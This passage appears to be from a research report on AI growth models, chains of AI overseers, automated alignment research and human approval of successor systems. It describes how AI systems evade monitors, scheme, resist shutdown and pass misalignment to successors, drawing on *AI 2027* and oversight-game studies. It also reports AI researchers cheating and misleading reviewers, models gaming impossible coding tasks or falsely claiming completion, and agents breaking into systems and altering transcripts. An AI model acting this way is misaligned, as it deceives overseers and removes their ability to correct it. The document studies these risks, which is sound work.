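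A misaligned system might not reduce u at all. If it wanted more capable successors that shared its aims, it would have a strong reason to do excellent research. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors in this way. Progress would follow the top row of the table, and people would find out only later that the research they had paid for served the system's aims rather than their own.

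Most of these models also treat human researchers as replaceable by AI. Whitfill and Wu define labour as the number of human researchers plus the number of AI copies, so one more copy makes up for one missing person. This is reasonable for writing code but not for approval. If every new training method needs a human signature, no number of copies can replace the person who signs. Human review would then limit progress in the same way that scarce computing power does when σ is below 1. A modeller who adds people and AI copies together therefore assumes that no such signature is required.

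The equation does show which deliberate slowdowns would change the shape of the curve. Halving the computing power, like spending half the labour on supervision, reduces the pace to 59 per cent and leaves p at 1.25. A fixed limit on total AI research labour would do more, because the company would have to use fewer chips for research as its software improved. L would then be constant and p would fall to 1 − β, or 0.5 in this example, so progress would slow over time. The limit would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure how much research a chip is doing.

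Forecasters can instead state that they are leaving such choices out. The AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario *AI 2027*, made its 2026 forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible, so a decision to go more slowly would not prove them wrong.

### Catastrophe as a yearly risk

Some economists include danger as a fixed chance of catastrophe. Charles Jones took this approach in 2024 to ask how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it richer but might destroy it.

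In a simple version with round numbers, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it whenever they like and keep the wealth they have gained. At the start, they value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then brings a gain of 10 per cent and an expected loss of 1 per cent times six, or 6 per cent, so they keep using it.

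As people get richer, further wealth adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. Suppose that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being. After 40 years, a year of life is then worth ten times yearly consumption, the expected loss has risen to 10 per cent, and they should stop. By then consumption has grown about 55-fold, but there has been a 33 per cent chance that everyone died before that point.

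The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra wealth. If well-being levels off faster, so that no amount of consumption could raise it by more than about 17 per cent, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be 12 per cent from the beginning, and they should never start.

This approach makes two incompatible assumptions about control. It treats the 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe as a fixed property of the technology that supervision can't reduce. But it also assumes that people can always switch the AI off, even after they have depended on it for 40 years and it has made everyone 55 times richer. If they could switch it off only during the first ten years, carrying on past that point would mean facing the risk every year for good, and catastrophe would eventually become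 almost certain. They should then stop in year 10, 30 years earlier than in the original calculation.

The yearly risk would probably change as well. It might rise from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent if supervision failed to keep up with the machines. A society that had estimated the risk from its first ten years would then badly underestimate the later risk, much like the people in Bostrom's story of the treacherous turn, who are misled by their good safety record.

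Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell have argued that faster growth may reduce the total risk, partly because a society can pass more quickly through a dangerous stage of technology. If such a stage carries a risk of 0.5 per cent a year and lasts a century, the total risk is about 39 per cent. Passing through it in half the time lowers the risk to about 22 per cent. They also expect richer societies to spend more on safety.

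Good's claim that survival depended on building the machine early rested on a similar argument. The argument works best for dangers that exist whether or not anyone makes progress, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons. If the danger comes from each new AI system, faster progress fits the same number of risky steps into fewer years and leaves less time to check each one.

### Reasons to leave control out

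In practice, modellers omit control because nobody has good numbers for it. Cunningham and colleagues could find no public data even on how much computing power companies use to run AI researchers. To estimate u, a modeller would also need to know how much of the resulting work served its intended purpose. Adding an invented value for u might make an equation look more complete without making it more reliable.

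A growth model is also useful to people who disagree about control, because those who trust AI systems and those who fear them both need to know whether progress would accelerate. Chan and colleagues discuss the loss of oversight at length but leave it out of their growth calculation. Readers can therefore judge each part separately, as long as they don't take the calculation as evidence that people would still be in charge.

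A stronger defence would be that growth models need no term for control because people never lose it. El Louadi (2025) supplies a premise for this defence in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, although he wrote to dispute the idea of an intelligence explosion, not to justify growth models. He argues that people choose both the objectives that current AI systems optimise and the data they use. Even when systems improve by playing against themselves or by simulated evolution, he writes, people define the range of possible solutions and the measure of success. If he is right, growth models should treat AI labour like any other tool.

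He adds that nobody has observed sustained, autonomous self-improvement, and that attempts to produce it level off after one or two rounds. This is consistent with Cunningham and colleagues' estimate that the loop is still below its threshold. His other evidence is weaker. He presents a smooth curve of AI progress with no sign of acceleration, but he calculated it from the growth of computing power and a known formula, so it would have looked smooth regardless of how the systems actually performed. He also points out that yearly gains on a popular exam for AI systems fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose. But scores can't go above 100 per cent, so the gains had to shrink as systems approached that limit.

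Some of his claims are now out of date. In November 2025 he wrote that people had supplied every major new idea in AI design. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. They also cite work in which AI systems sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 per cent of the approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025.

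People still chose the overall goal in each of these cases. They built the system that wrote the paper, and they decided what Anthropic's code was for. So El Louadi's central claim may still be true at the highest level, while machines take over the choices below it. A company that sets one objective for a month of automated research leaves far more decisions to the system than one that reviews each experiment.

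But choosing an objective doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue it as intended. OpenAI's staff set the task for the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they chose neither the target nor the attempt to alter the transcripts. The coin-collecting agent also went wrong, although the researchers had fully defined its measure of success. People can therefore set every objective, as El Louadi says they do, even when u is well below 1. Chan and colleagues report that recent generations of AI systems have become harder to oversee, which would make a fall in u harder to notice.

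## AI systems that supervise and align their successors, 2025 and 2026

A few thousand people can't check the work of millions of AI systems doing research, but they could have other AI systems check it. People would supervise a system they still understood, that system would supervise a more capable one, and so on. Researchers call this approach scalable oversight. Some plans also have each system do the research needed to align its successor. Either way, human control over the most capable system depends on every step of supervision or alignment between people and that system.

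### Who oversees whom in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a chain is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, builds a series of systems called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, each of which helps create the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues state on the *AI 2027* website that they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the story is not a recommendation.

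In the story, OpenBrain's safety team tries to align Agent-3 in April 2027, and Agent-2 helps to supervise it. The team can't set Agent-3's goals directly, and when it corrects a bad behaviour, it can't tell whether it has removed the cause. People need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. Agent-2 keeps their workload manageable, but it is less capable than Agent-3. Agent-3 tells fewer detectable lies as it trains, which could mean that it has become more honest or better at lying.

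By September, Agent-3 is supervising Agent-4. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does about a year of thinking every week. Agent-4 reasons in an internal code that Agent-3 can't follow, just as people can't follow Agent-3's, and it has a good idea of how to impress Agent-3. OpenBrain's staff now know about as much about what goes on as a board of directors knows about its company.

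Alignment fails because OpenBrain mostly trains Agent-4 to succeed at difficult tasks and can reward honesty only where somebody can check the answer. Agent-4 ends up wanting to succeed at tasks and to advance AI, and it treats its other instructions as a nuisance it has to comply with. It doesn't try to escape, because people will let it design Agent-5 as long as they trust it, and it plans to align Agent-5 to itself.

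Agent-4 intends to pass its goals on faithfully, but they are the wrong goals, so goal stability works against the people who wanted it. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that all of Agent-4's predecessors were misaligned too, so at no point does an aligned system produce a misaligned one. Supervision does change, since people could catch and patch Agent-1's faults but nobody can reliably do this for Agent-4.

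### The two endings and the later scenarios

Signs of the deception emerge before Agent-4 has finished its successor, and the story then splits into different endings. In the "race" ending, a committee of executives and officials votes six to four to continue, according to the study notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*. Agent-4 aligns Agent-5 to itself, and humanity eventually dies out.

In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. According to TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario* (2025), the government then brings in outside oversight, external researchers join the alignment work, and the company switches to designs whose written reasoning people can read, so they can catch misalignment as it emerges. A committee of company leaders and government officials controls the resulting superintelligence, which leaves power with very few people even in the hopeful ending.

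The two endings of AI 2027 start with the same technology and diverge because of a human decision. But that decision matters only because the evidence appeared in time and the shutdown worked. The team admits in a note that the second ending was harder to write because they were trying to reach a good outcome "starting from a rather difficult situation".

The AI Futures Project has since changed some of these assumptions. In its *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it, and the new story also changes the successful shutdown of Agent-4. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy identifies Agent-4's resistance as one of the story's two main assumptions. If Agent-4 can resist, people who discover the problem may no longer be able to fix it.

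The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A* and published in 2026, recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. People control the pace of the takeoff in this scenario, whereas in *AI 2027* they mostly react to it. As a recommendation, the scenario is not evidence that governments will act this way, though the group calls it plausible enough to aim for.

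### Oversight as a contest

A scenario can show how a weaker supervisor might fail, but it gives no failure rate. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure one. They had language models play games in which one side, the Guard, tries to keep control or detect deception, and the other, the Houdini, tries to defeat it. They then gave every model a separate Elo rating for each role. If G is the Guard's rating and H is the Houdini's,

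chance that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, 24 per cent of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9 per cent when it is 400 points behind.

These ratings measure skill at one game. To measure general ability, Engels and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare chatbots' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as anyone can. The slope of the rising section shows how much greater general ability improves play in each role.

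The table gives their estimates for an overseer that starts 400 points of general ability below the system it must control. Each figure is for the best possible number of intermediate overseers.

| Game | The overseer's task | Who gains more from greater ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group of players | Overseer | 13.5% |
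| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a program | System under oversight | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

The Debate result is worse than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. In the other three games, the overseer fails about 90% of the time. The success rate falls further as the gap widens.

The slopes are more encouraging, because in three of the games a given improvement in general ability helps the overseer more than its opponent. This kind of oversight would therefore get easier if both sides improved and the gap between them stayed the same. Even in Backdoor Code, more capable models did better mainly because they produced working programs more often. Their working hidden faults were no harder to detect than those of less capable models.

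The games are much simpler than supervising a research laboratory. The models were instructed to play their roles, and a model that pretends to escape in a game might not manage it in a real company. Chatbot Arena measures what users like, which isn't quite the same as ability. The percentages show how quickly oversight can fail in these games as the gap in ability grows, but they are not estimates for Agent-3 and Agent-4.

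### When a chain of overseers helps

Engels and colleagues also asked whether intermediate overseers would help. In what they call nested scalable oversight, a trusted system oversees a slightly more capable one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Each step is easier than overseeing the final system directly, but every step has to succeed.

Whether this works depends on whether the overseer or the system it oversees has the advantage when they are equally capable. The table applies the formula to two invented cases. In both, the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. At equal general ability, the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game in one case, and the system it oversees has a 100-point advantage in the other.

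| Number of steps | Overall success if overseers have the advantage | Overall success if the systems they oversee have it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.05% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.001% |

In the favourable case, an overseer facing the final system directly is 400 points behind in the game. With four steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points above it in general ability, so it is 200 points ahead in the game and wins 76 per cent of the time. The chance of winning all four contests is about 33 per cent. With eight steps, each contest is easier, but the chance of winning all eight is lower. In the unfavourable case, every overseer is behind however small the steps are, so extra steps only add chances to fail. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best when the overseer's disadvantage is extreme.

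A company could therefore make oversight more likely to succeed by choosing tasks that favour the overseer, for instance by requiring the system to show its work in a way that is easy to check. Adding more overseers won't compensate for a task that favours the system they are watching.

The calculation treats the steps as independent, and Engels and colleagues tested only single steps. It also assumes that a system becomes trustworthy once an overseer has beaten it, but losing to an overseer doesn't make a system fit to oversee the next one. For the chain to work, people must also align each system after overseeing it, and the games don't test that.

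### Whether errors accumulate

Two simple calculations give opposite impressions of a long chain of AI systems that each align their successor. In one, alignment either survives a handover or is lost for good. If each handover preserves alignment with probability 0.95, it survives ten handovers with probability 0.60. If the probability per handover is 0.99, it survives ten with probability 0.90.

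In the other, alignment comes in degrees. Let e be a system's error, such as the percentage of tasks on which it acts against its overseers' wishes. Each generation passes on a fraction, c, of its error and adds 1 percentage point of its own:

next error = ce + 1

If c is 0.5, the error settles at 2 per cent, because half of 2, plus 1, is 2. For any c below 1, it settles at 1/(1 − c) per cent. If c is above 1, each generation magnifies the faults it inherits and the error grows without limit, or in practice until the system is wrong about everything. The table starts the second calculation with a perfect system.

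| Handovers | Chance of survival at 0.95 each | Chance of survival at 0.99 each | Error if c = 0.5 | Error if c = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% | 1.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 2% | 26% |
| 15 | 46% | 86% | 2% | 72% |

With c at 0.5, the first system does not have to be nearly perfect. If its error is 20 per cent, its fifth successor's error is less than 3 per cent. Christiano's basin of attraction works this way, because a system that is corrigible enough helps remove its successor's faults. In the other calculation, nothing later repairs a bad handover.

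Engels and colleagues suggest expressing the risk as a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of having kept control to fall to one half. If each handover has a 5 per cent chance of permanent failure, the half-life is about 13.5 handovers, which is almost seven years at one handover every six months but just over a year at one a month. A faster explosion therefore shortens the half-life in calendar time even if no single handover becomes riskier.

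Which calculation is closer to the truth depends mostly on whether a slightly misaligned system still helps people to correct it. If it does, errors can shrink. But if a small difference in goals is enough to make a system hide from its overseers, as in Agent-4's case, alignment is more like something a handover either keeps or loses. It also matters whether people can return to an earlier, trusted system after a bad handover, which would keep the loss from being permanent.

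Researchers could estimate c by giving a model a known fault, having it help train a successor, and measuring how much of the fault the successor shows. They would have to repeat the experiment with larger gaps in ability, because c might be 0.5 while the overseer can follow the work but rise above 1 once it can't. Failures may also be correlated. If the same blind spot affects every handover, ten successes are weaker evidence that the eleventh will succeed than they seem.

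### A model of cooperative and uncooperative labour

*Dynamical models of AI governability*, by the research group EleutherAI, develops the second calculation into a fuller model. The model takes the growth of AI labour as given and tracks the share that is "uncooperative". Labour counts as uncooperative if it shows behaviour that thorough later audits would flag as bad and that tends to produce successors with the same behaviour.

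In the model, cooperative systems accidentally produce some uncooperative ones, a process called leakage. People and cooperative systems find and correct some of the bad behaviour, while uncooperative systems make detection harder and help to build more systems like themselves. The outcome depends on whether correction keeps pace with the spread of uncooperative systems. Cooperative systems do much of the detection work, so if correction falls behind, catching up becomes harder.

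With EleutherAI's central estimates, the uncooperative share settles at about 25 per cent, well above the 10 per cent that it somewhat arbitrarily treats as high risk. The share would fall to just under 10 per cent if leakage were half as high, if uncooperative systems were about 30 per cent worse at propagating themselves, or if detection and repair were three to six times as effective. All of these changes are within EleutherAI's ranges of uncertainty, so the model doesn't establish that people would lose control.

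People do not hand over control at any single moment in this model. On the median bad path, the uncooperative share reaches 20 per cent when AI contributes ten times as much labour as people do. If AI labour keeps growing exponentially, this happens about 1.4 years after it first matches human labour. On the fastest of these bad paths, it takes about five months. Rising misbehaviour usually shows up in audits, but every good path has a bad one that looks almost the same.

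EleutherAI agrees with *AI 2027* that warning signs would be hard to suppress completely and that a large slowdown might be necessary to restore cooperation. It disagrees about leakage. EleutherAI reads the scenario as having leakage rise sharply, then fall just as sharply once developers become careful, while its own model keeps leakage constant. It thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

The model's weakest assumption is that all misbehaviour propagates itself. EleutherAI accepts that this isn't true today, and if only a fraction of misbehaviour ever propagates itself, the uncooperative share stays small. EleutherAI's prediction that newer audits would find more misbehaviour in the same older models has some support, since it reports that Anthropic's published evaluations show this. Developers who rely on the audits available at a handover may therefore underestimate the error they are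 passing on.

### Good's proviso as a research programme

Good's proviso was that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In automated alignment research, each system in a series instead helps people align the next one. People ask for this advice while the successor is still in training, but the system giving it must also be docile.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) considers whether language models, which already help to develop their successors, could also help to align them. It is based on Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents did better than human researchers.

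The largest test so far came in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known faults in a small open model, including deception, power seeking, inventing facts, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five copies of Claude worked in parallel on each fault.

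Each copy surveyed the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper on it, and trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program then scored the result on three to five public tests of the fault, and the copies shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours. To guard against false success, Chen and colleagues hid the test questions from the copies, didn't let them use a stronger model as a teacher, and counted an attempt as a failure if the trained model became clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

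The highest-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved results on an extra test hidden from the copies. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also reduced almost every fault in open-ended conversations where another AI tried to provoke them. The improvements were often partial. In comparisons on sycophancy, the full set-up closed 23 to 29 per cent of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score.

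For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't consider this a fair comparison, because the people couldn't see their results and try again, while the automated result is the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. They suggest that people choose the tests, automated researchers search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods.

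Another experiment comes closer to the chain in *AI 2027*. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 align an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used only about 2,400 training examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an alignment audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released version, which had undergone Anthropic's full alignment training.

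The gap in ability was only two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The early version had already received some training relevant to alignment. Sonnet 5 was also working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65 per cent figure, so the result provides little evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

Monitoring found that the automated researchers had cheated in 39 of the 1,601 methods in the main experiments, or 2.4 per cent. Most cases were harmless, such as resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a higher score by chance, but in a few the system tried to mislead its reviewer. None of these methods became a reported result. The model that confirmed the cases was also Opus 4.8, so the count would omit any kind of cheating that it fails to recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

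The study is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's blog. The paper's title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", describes the evidence better. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* calls the results "early positive signals".

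### Mistakes that pass review

Three months earlier, four researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute had argued in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that such programmes could fail even if every AI researcher were trying to help. They consider a chain in which Agent N works with people to assess the safety of Agent N+1. The assessment estimates the probability that the new system is scheming, meaning that it is pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the company puts Agent N+1 to work, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

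They worry about research that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside deliberate sabotage and research that everyone can see has failed.

1. Nobody can safely measure a powerful system's alignment directly, by giving it the chance to do serious harm and watching what happens.
2. Researchers must therefore use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it reveals.
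3. People are systematically bad at some of these judgements, so their approval doesn't show that a conclusion is correct.
4. AI systems that learn from human approval will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.
5. A safety assessment can therefore survive careful human review and still be badly wrong.

Combining test results can also mislead if the tests share a flaw. Suppose a system is given ten tests, and people initially think it is as likely as not to be scheming. An honest system would pass every test, and a scheming one would pass each test half the time. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1 per cent. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any scheming system pass, the probability after ten passes is about 9 per cent. An assessment that assumed independence would then understate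 the probability of scheming by a factor of about 90, even if each test report were accurate.

Bowkis and colleagues think shared assumptions would be a bigger problem in research by AI systems than in research by humans. Copies of one model have the same training and blind spots, make mistakes that don't resemble human ones, and produce far more work than people can read. Nineteenth-century physicists shared the mistaken belief that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. They could discover their error through later experiments, but a company that wrongly trusts a dangerous AI system may not get another attempt.

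Bowkis and colleagues present fairly strong evidence that current systems produce misleading work. They report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29 per cent of samples. People can easily catch many of these errors now. The prediction that later errors will be harder to catch is plausible, but Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how quickly that would happen.

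Chen and colleagues reply that their experiments avoid the problem because tests fixed in advance, rather than open-ended human opinion, decide whether a method works. This is a good answer for the ten faults they studied, but it doesn't settle whether those tests capture what matters in a much more capable system. They accept that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they point out that an automated researcher has no test to improve on when it faces a new kind of fault.

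There is also pressure to automate the tests. Yang and colleagues include evaluation in their self-improving loop because fixed tests soon go out of date and human evaluation can't keep up with a growing system. If AI systems designed the tests, any flaw in a test would spread to all research that relied on it.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) offers a more general reply. He proposes using automated researchers first on experiments that would improve evaluation, including methods for overseeing stronger systems, inspecting their internal workings and detecting scheming. People would then have better tools before they delegated the harder judgements. This order makes sense because some of these tools are easy to check. For example, researchers can plant a hidden fault in a model and test whether a method finds it. Bowkis and colleagues would still ask how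 anyone could know that a tool that finds planted faults also finds natural ones.

### The last alignment work

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, objects to full automation for another reason. If people hand all alignment research to an AI system, creating that system is the last alignment work they do. If the combined process they start is not aligned with humanity, they cannot correct it later. He calls relying on this a "Hail Mary" approach, after the long, desperate pass in American football.

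He allows one possible exception for a system that could simulate people faithfully, because consulting the simulations would arguably count as further human input. But nobody can build such a system now, and a less faithful simulation would just be the system's own learned model of what people want. That model could contain the mistakes people would have wanted to correct.

Conitzer's either-or is open to question. If c is below 1, people need a first system that reduces errors, which is a much lower standard than already being right about everything. The last human task would then be easier, but it would still be the last, so people would have to establish beforehand that c would remain below 1 for systems far more capable than any they had tested. Conitzer notes that leading AI models have shown several new kinds of safety failure in the past two years, and he isn't sure anyone clearly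 anticipated them. An estimate of c based on known faults wouldn't cover such failures.

The objection has less force against partial automation, and Conitzer agrees that some help from highly capable AI seems a good idea. EleutherAI's model also suggests that the transfer of work could take a long time, with people adjusting it throughout. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research, but warn that people who take less part in AI development may lose the expertise they need to find and fix problems. A company could then keep humans formally in charge of alignment while they became less able to do the work.

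Chen and colleagues' systems could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train. But some faults might appear only when a system works on its own for days, and measuring them could take many long runs. Chen and colleagues therefore warn that even if automated alignment research works and continues to improve, it might still fall behind capability.

Bowkis and colleagues propose ways to test how well people and AI systems can review such research. One is to have an AI system hide errors in a collection of papers and have a separate team, with AI help, try to find them. Another is to give automated researchers the records of a finished project, where people know the right answer but the results came too late to be in the automated researchers' training data. EleutherAI adds that companies should preserve old models and audits, because applying new audits to old models would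 show how much misbehaviour people had missed when they approved each successor.

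## Human approval, pauses and the decision to begin, 2026

After people or AI systems examine a successor, somebody has to decide whether to put it to work, and that decision takes time. The wait is part of the generation time, which most growth equations leave out. In August 2026 Ord showed that generation time largely determines how explosive an intelligence explosion can be.

### Generation time and the vertical asymptote

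On a graph, the singularity that the growth equation gives when p is above 1 is a vertical asymptote. Ord models the same feedback in steps. He writes T_n for the time that the nth turn of the loop takes and ΔA_n for the capability it adds. He proves that capability has a vertical asymptote exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + ... add up to a finite total.
- The gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + ... grow beyond every limit.

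Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if infinitely many turns fit into that time, because a finite number of finite gains has a finite sum. If the gains have a finite total, capability stays finite even after infinitely many turns.

Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, because 2 + 1 + 0.5 + ... adds up to four years while capability doubles at every turn. Suppose instead that the turns take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months, with the nth taking 12/n months. The turns still shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if every turn multiplies capability a millionfold. Progress would still be fast, since about 12,000 turns would fit into the first ten years.

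If every turn takes at least some minimum time, there is no asymptote, however large the gains. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Designing a successor to today's chip-making technology could take decades, and improving pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from a mass of data, takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but Ord expects those gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate until turns reach their minimum length, then continue as a very fast exponential before levelling off.

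### A month of review

Ord doesn't apply the theorem to human approval, but an example shows how it would apply. Suppose people spend a month reviewing each new system in Solomonoff's series before it starts work on the next. The turns then take 25, 13, 7, 4 months and so on, but never less than one month. Their total grows without limit, so the asymptote at four years disappears.

Progress still becomes extremely fast. Once the research takes almost no time, capability doubles twelve times a year, a 4,096-fold increase. The table compares this with two other cases. In its last column, people approve each system only after they understand it, and each system takes twice as long to understand as the one before.

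| Doublings | Capability | No review | One month of review each | Review of 1 month, then 2, 4, 8 ... |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 24 months | 25 months | 25 months |
| 5 | 32 | 46.5 months | 51.5 months | 77.5 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | just under 48 months | 58 months | 89 years |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 48 months | 68 months | about 87,000 years |

A fixed month of review delays the millionfold system by less than two years. If review instead lasts until people understand the system, growth slows so much that capability rises by roughly the same amount each month. A company facing that slowdown would be under great pressure to limit review to a month, and its reviewers would then have to sign off whether or not they had finished.

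A fixed waiting period also doesn't limit the size of each jump in capability. If p is 2 and capability rises in monthly steps, each month can add the square of the present level. Capability then goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than 3 million. At the fifth review, people would be judging a system about 1,800 times as capable as the last one they approved. A limit on how far capability may rise in a month, which Ord lists among possible restrictions, would address this better than a delay.

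Conitzer doubts that approval would mean much in such a process. People might stop understanding the steps and approve them because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people would find it much harder to resist a superhuman system's arguments about its even more capable successor.

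### How much human effort research needs

There might be less to worry about if AI research could not go ahead without people. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, offers a model in which human effort stays proportional to the size of the task. He divides a task into E decisions. A fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the AI can't predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. People also have to check the output, correct mistakes and break the task into parts. If these cost c_v, c_c and c_d per decision, total human effort is

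H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)E

In one of Liang's simulations, 30 per cent of the decisions are novel. With an ordinary agent, people spend 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying one novel decision. With a better agent that catches 80 per cent of its own mistakes, they spend 0.36. But doubling the size of the task doubles the human effort with either agent.

He illustrates the need for regular checking with an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. It completes a hundred steps without error only 37 per cent of the time. Somebody has to check its work about every 22 steps to keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks above 80 per cent. A task with twice as many steps needs twice as many checks.

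Liang admits the proportionality is "essentially bookkeeping", because he assumes that a constant fraction of decisions needs a person. His simulations make the same assumption, so they don't test it. For outside evidence he cites a trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They were 19 per cent slower with AI tools, although they believed they had been 20 per cent faster. The trial used the tools of early 2025, and METR had difficulty following it up in 2026 because programmers refused to work without AI.

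The proportionality could also fail if an AI learned its user's wishes during a task and needed fewer and fewer instructions. Liang considers this the most likely way for his model to become wrong. Automated tests can also replace some human checking. He leaves out any AI that pursues goals of its own, since it wouldn't need a person to specify anything. That omission is serious for human control, because the effort in his equation is what people must put in to get the result they want. The machines may be able to continue without that effort and produce something else.

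On recursive self-improvement, Liang argues that new ideas depend on earlier ones, so extra copies of an AI would not speed up their discovery. An AI that thought a hundred times as fast as a person could still go through a year's worth of insights in under four days. In this discussion, H stands for the effort of either the AI system or its human overseers. But if the system can supply that effort, the bottleneck no longer keeps people involved.

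Liang's model is a version of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that says the part of a job that can't go faster limits the speed of the whole. The rule also helps to interpret the measures that AI companies publish. In August 2026, AI did 26 per cent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If AI did that share instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company's research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent, a hundred times. This is a simplification, because AI also helps people with the remaining work.

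Removing people from the last few tasks speeds up research far more than removing them from the first few, and approval is likely to be one of the last. A professor whom Field and colleagues interviewed predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans".

Companies have not reached that point. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. But the share of work AI does is a poor guide to who is in charge. A company could automate 99 per cent of its research and still have a person decide on every training run, or it could automate only 26 per cent, including its most important safety checks.

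### Visibility and limits

Automation weakens oversight partly because people who do less of the research come across fewer faults. Outsiders may see even less, because companies use their most capable systems internally before they sell them. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents went beyond the limits their developers had set.

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to send standard reports to governments and independent auditors. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, how the company decides to use a system more widely, and who oversees the system when it takes part in important research decisions. Some companies already publish figures, but they choose what to include. Governments could go further and have independent experts test systems before internal use, or place supervisors inside companies. American nuclear and bank regulators already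 work in a similar way.

Ord suggests that leading companies also report their generation times, but warns that measurements alone cannot show whether growth is heading for an asymptote. For example, capability that rises by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third is growing faster than exponentially, but it would never become infinite if that pattern continued. The distinction may matter little to regulators, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

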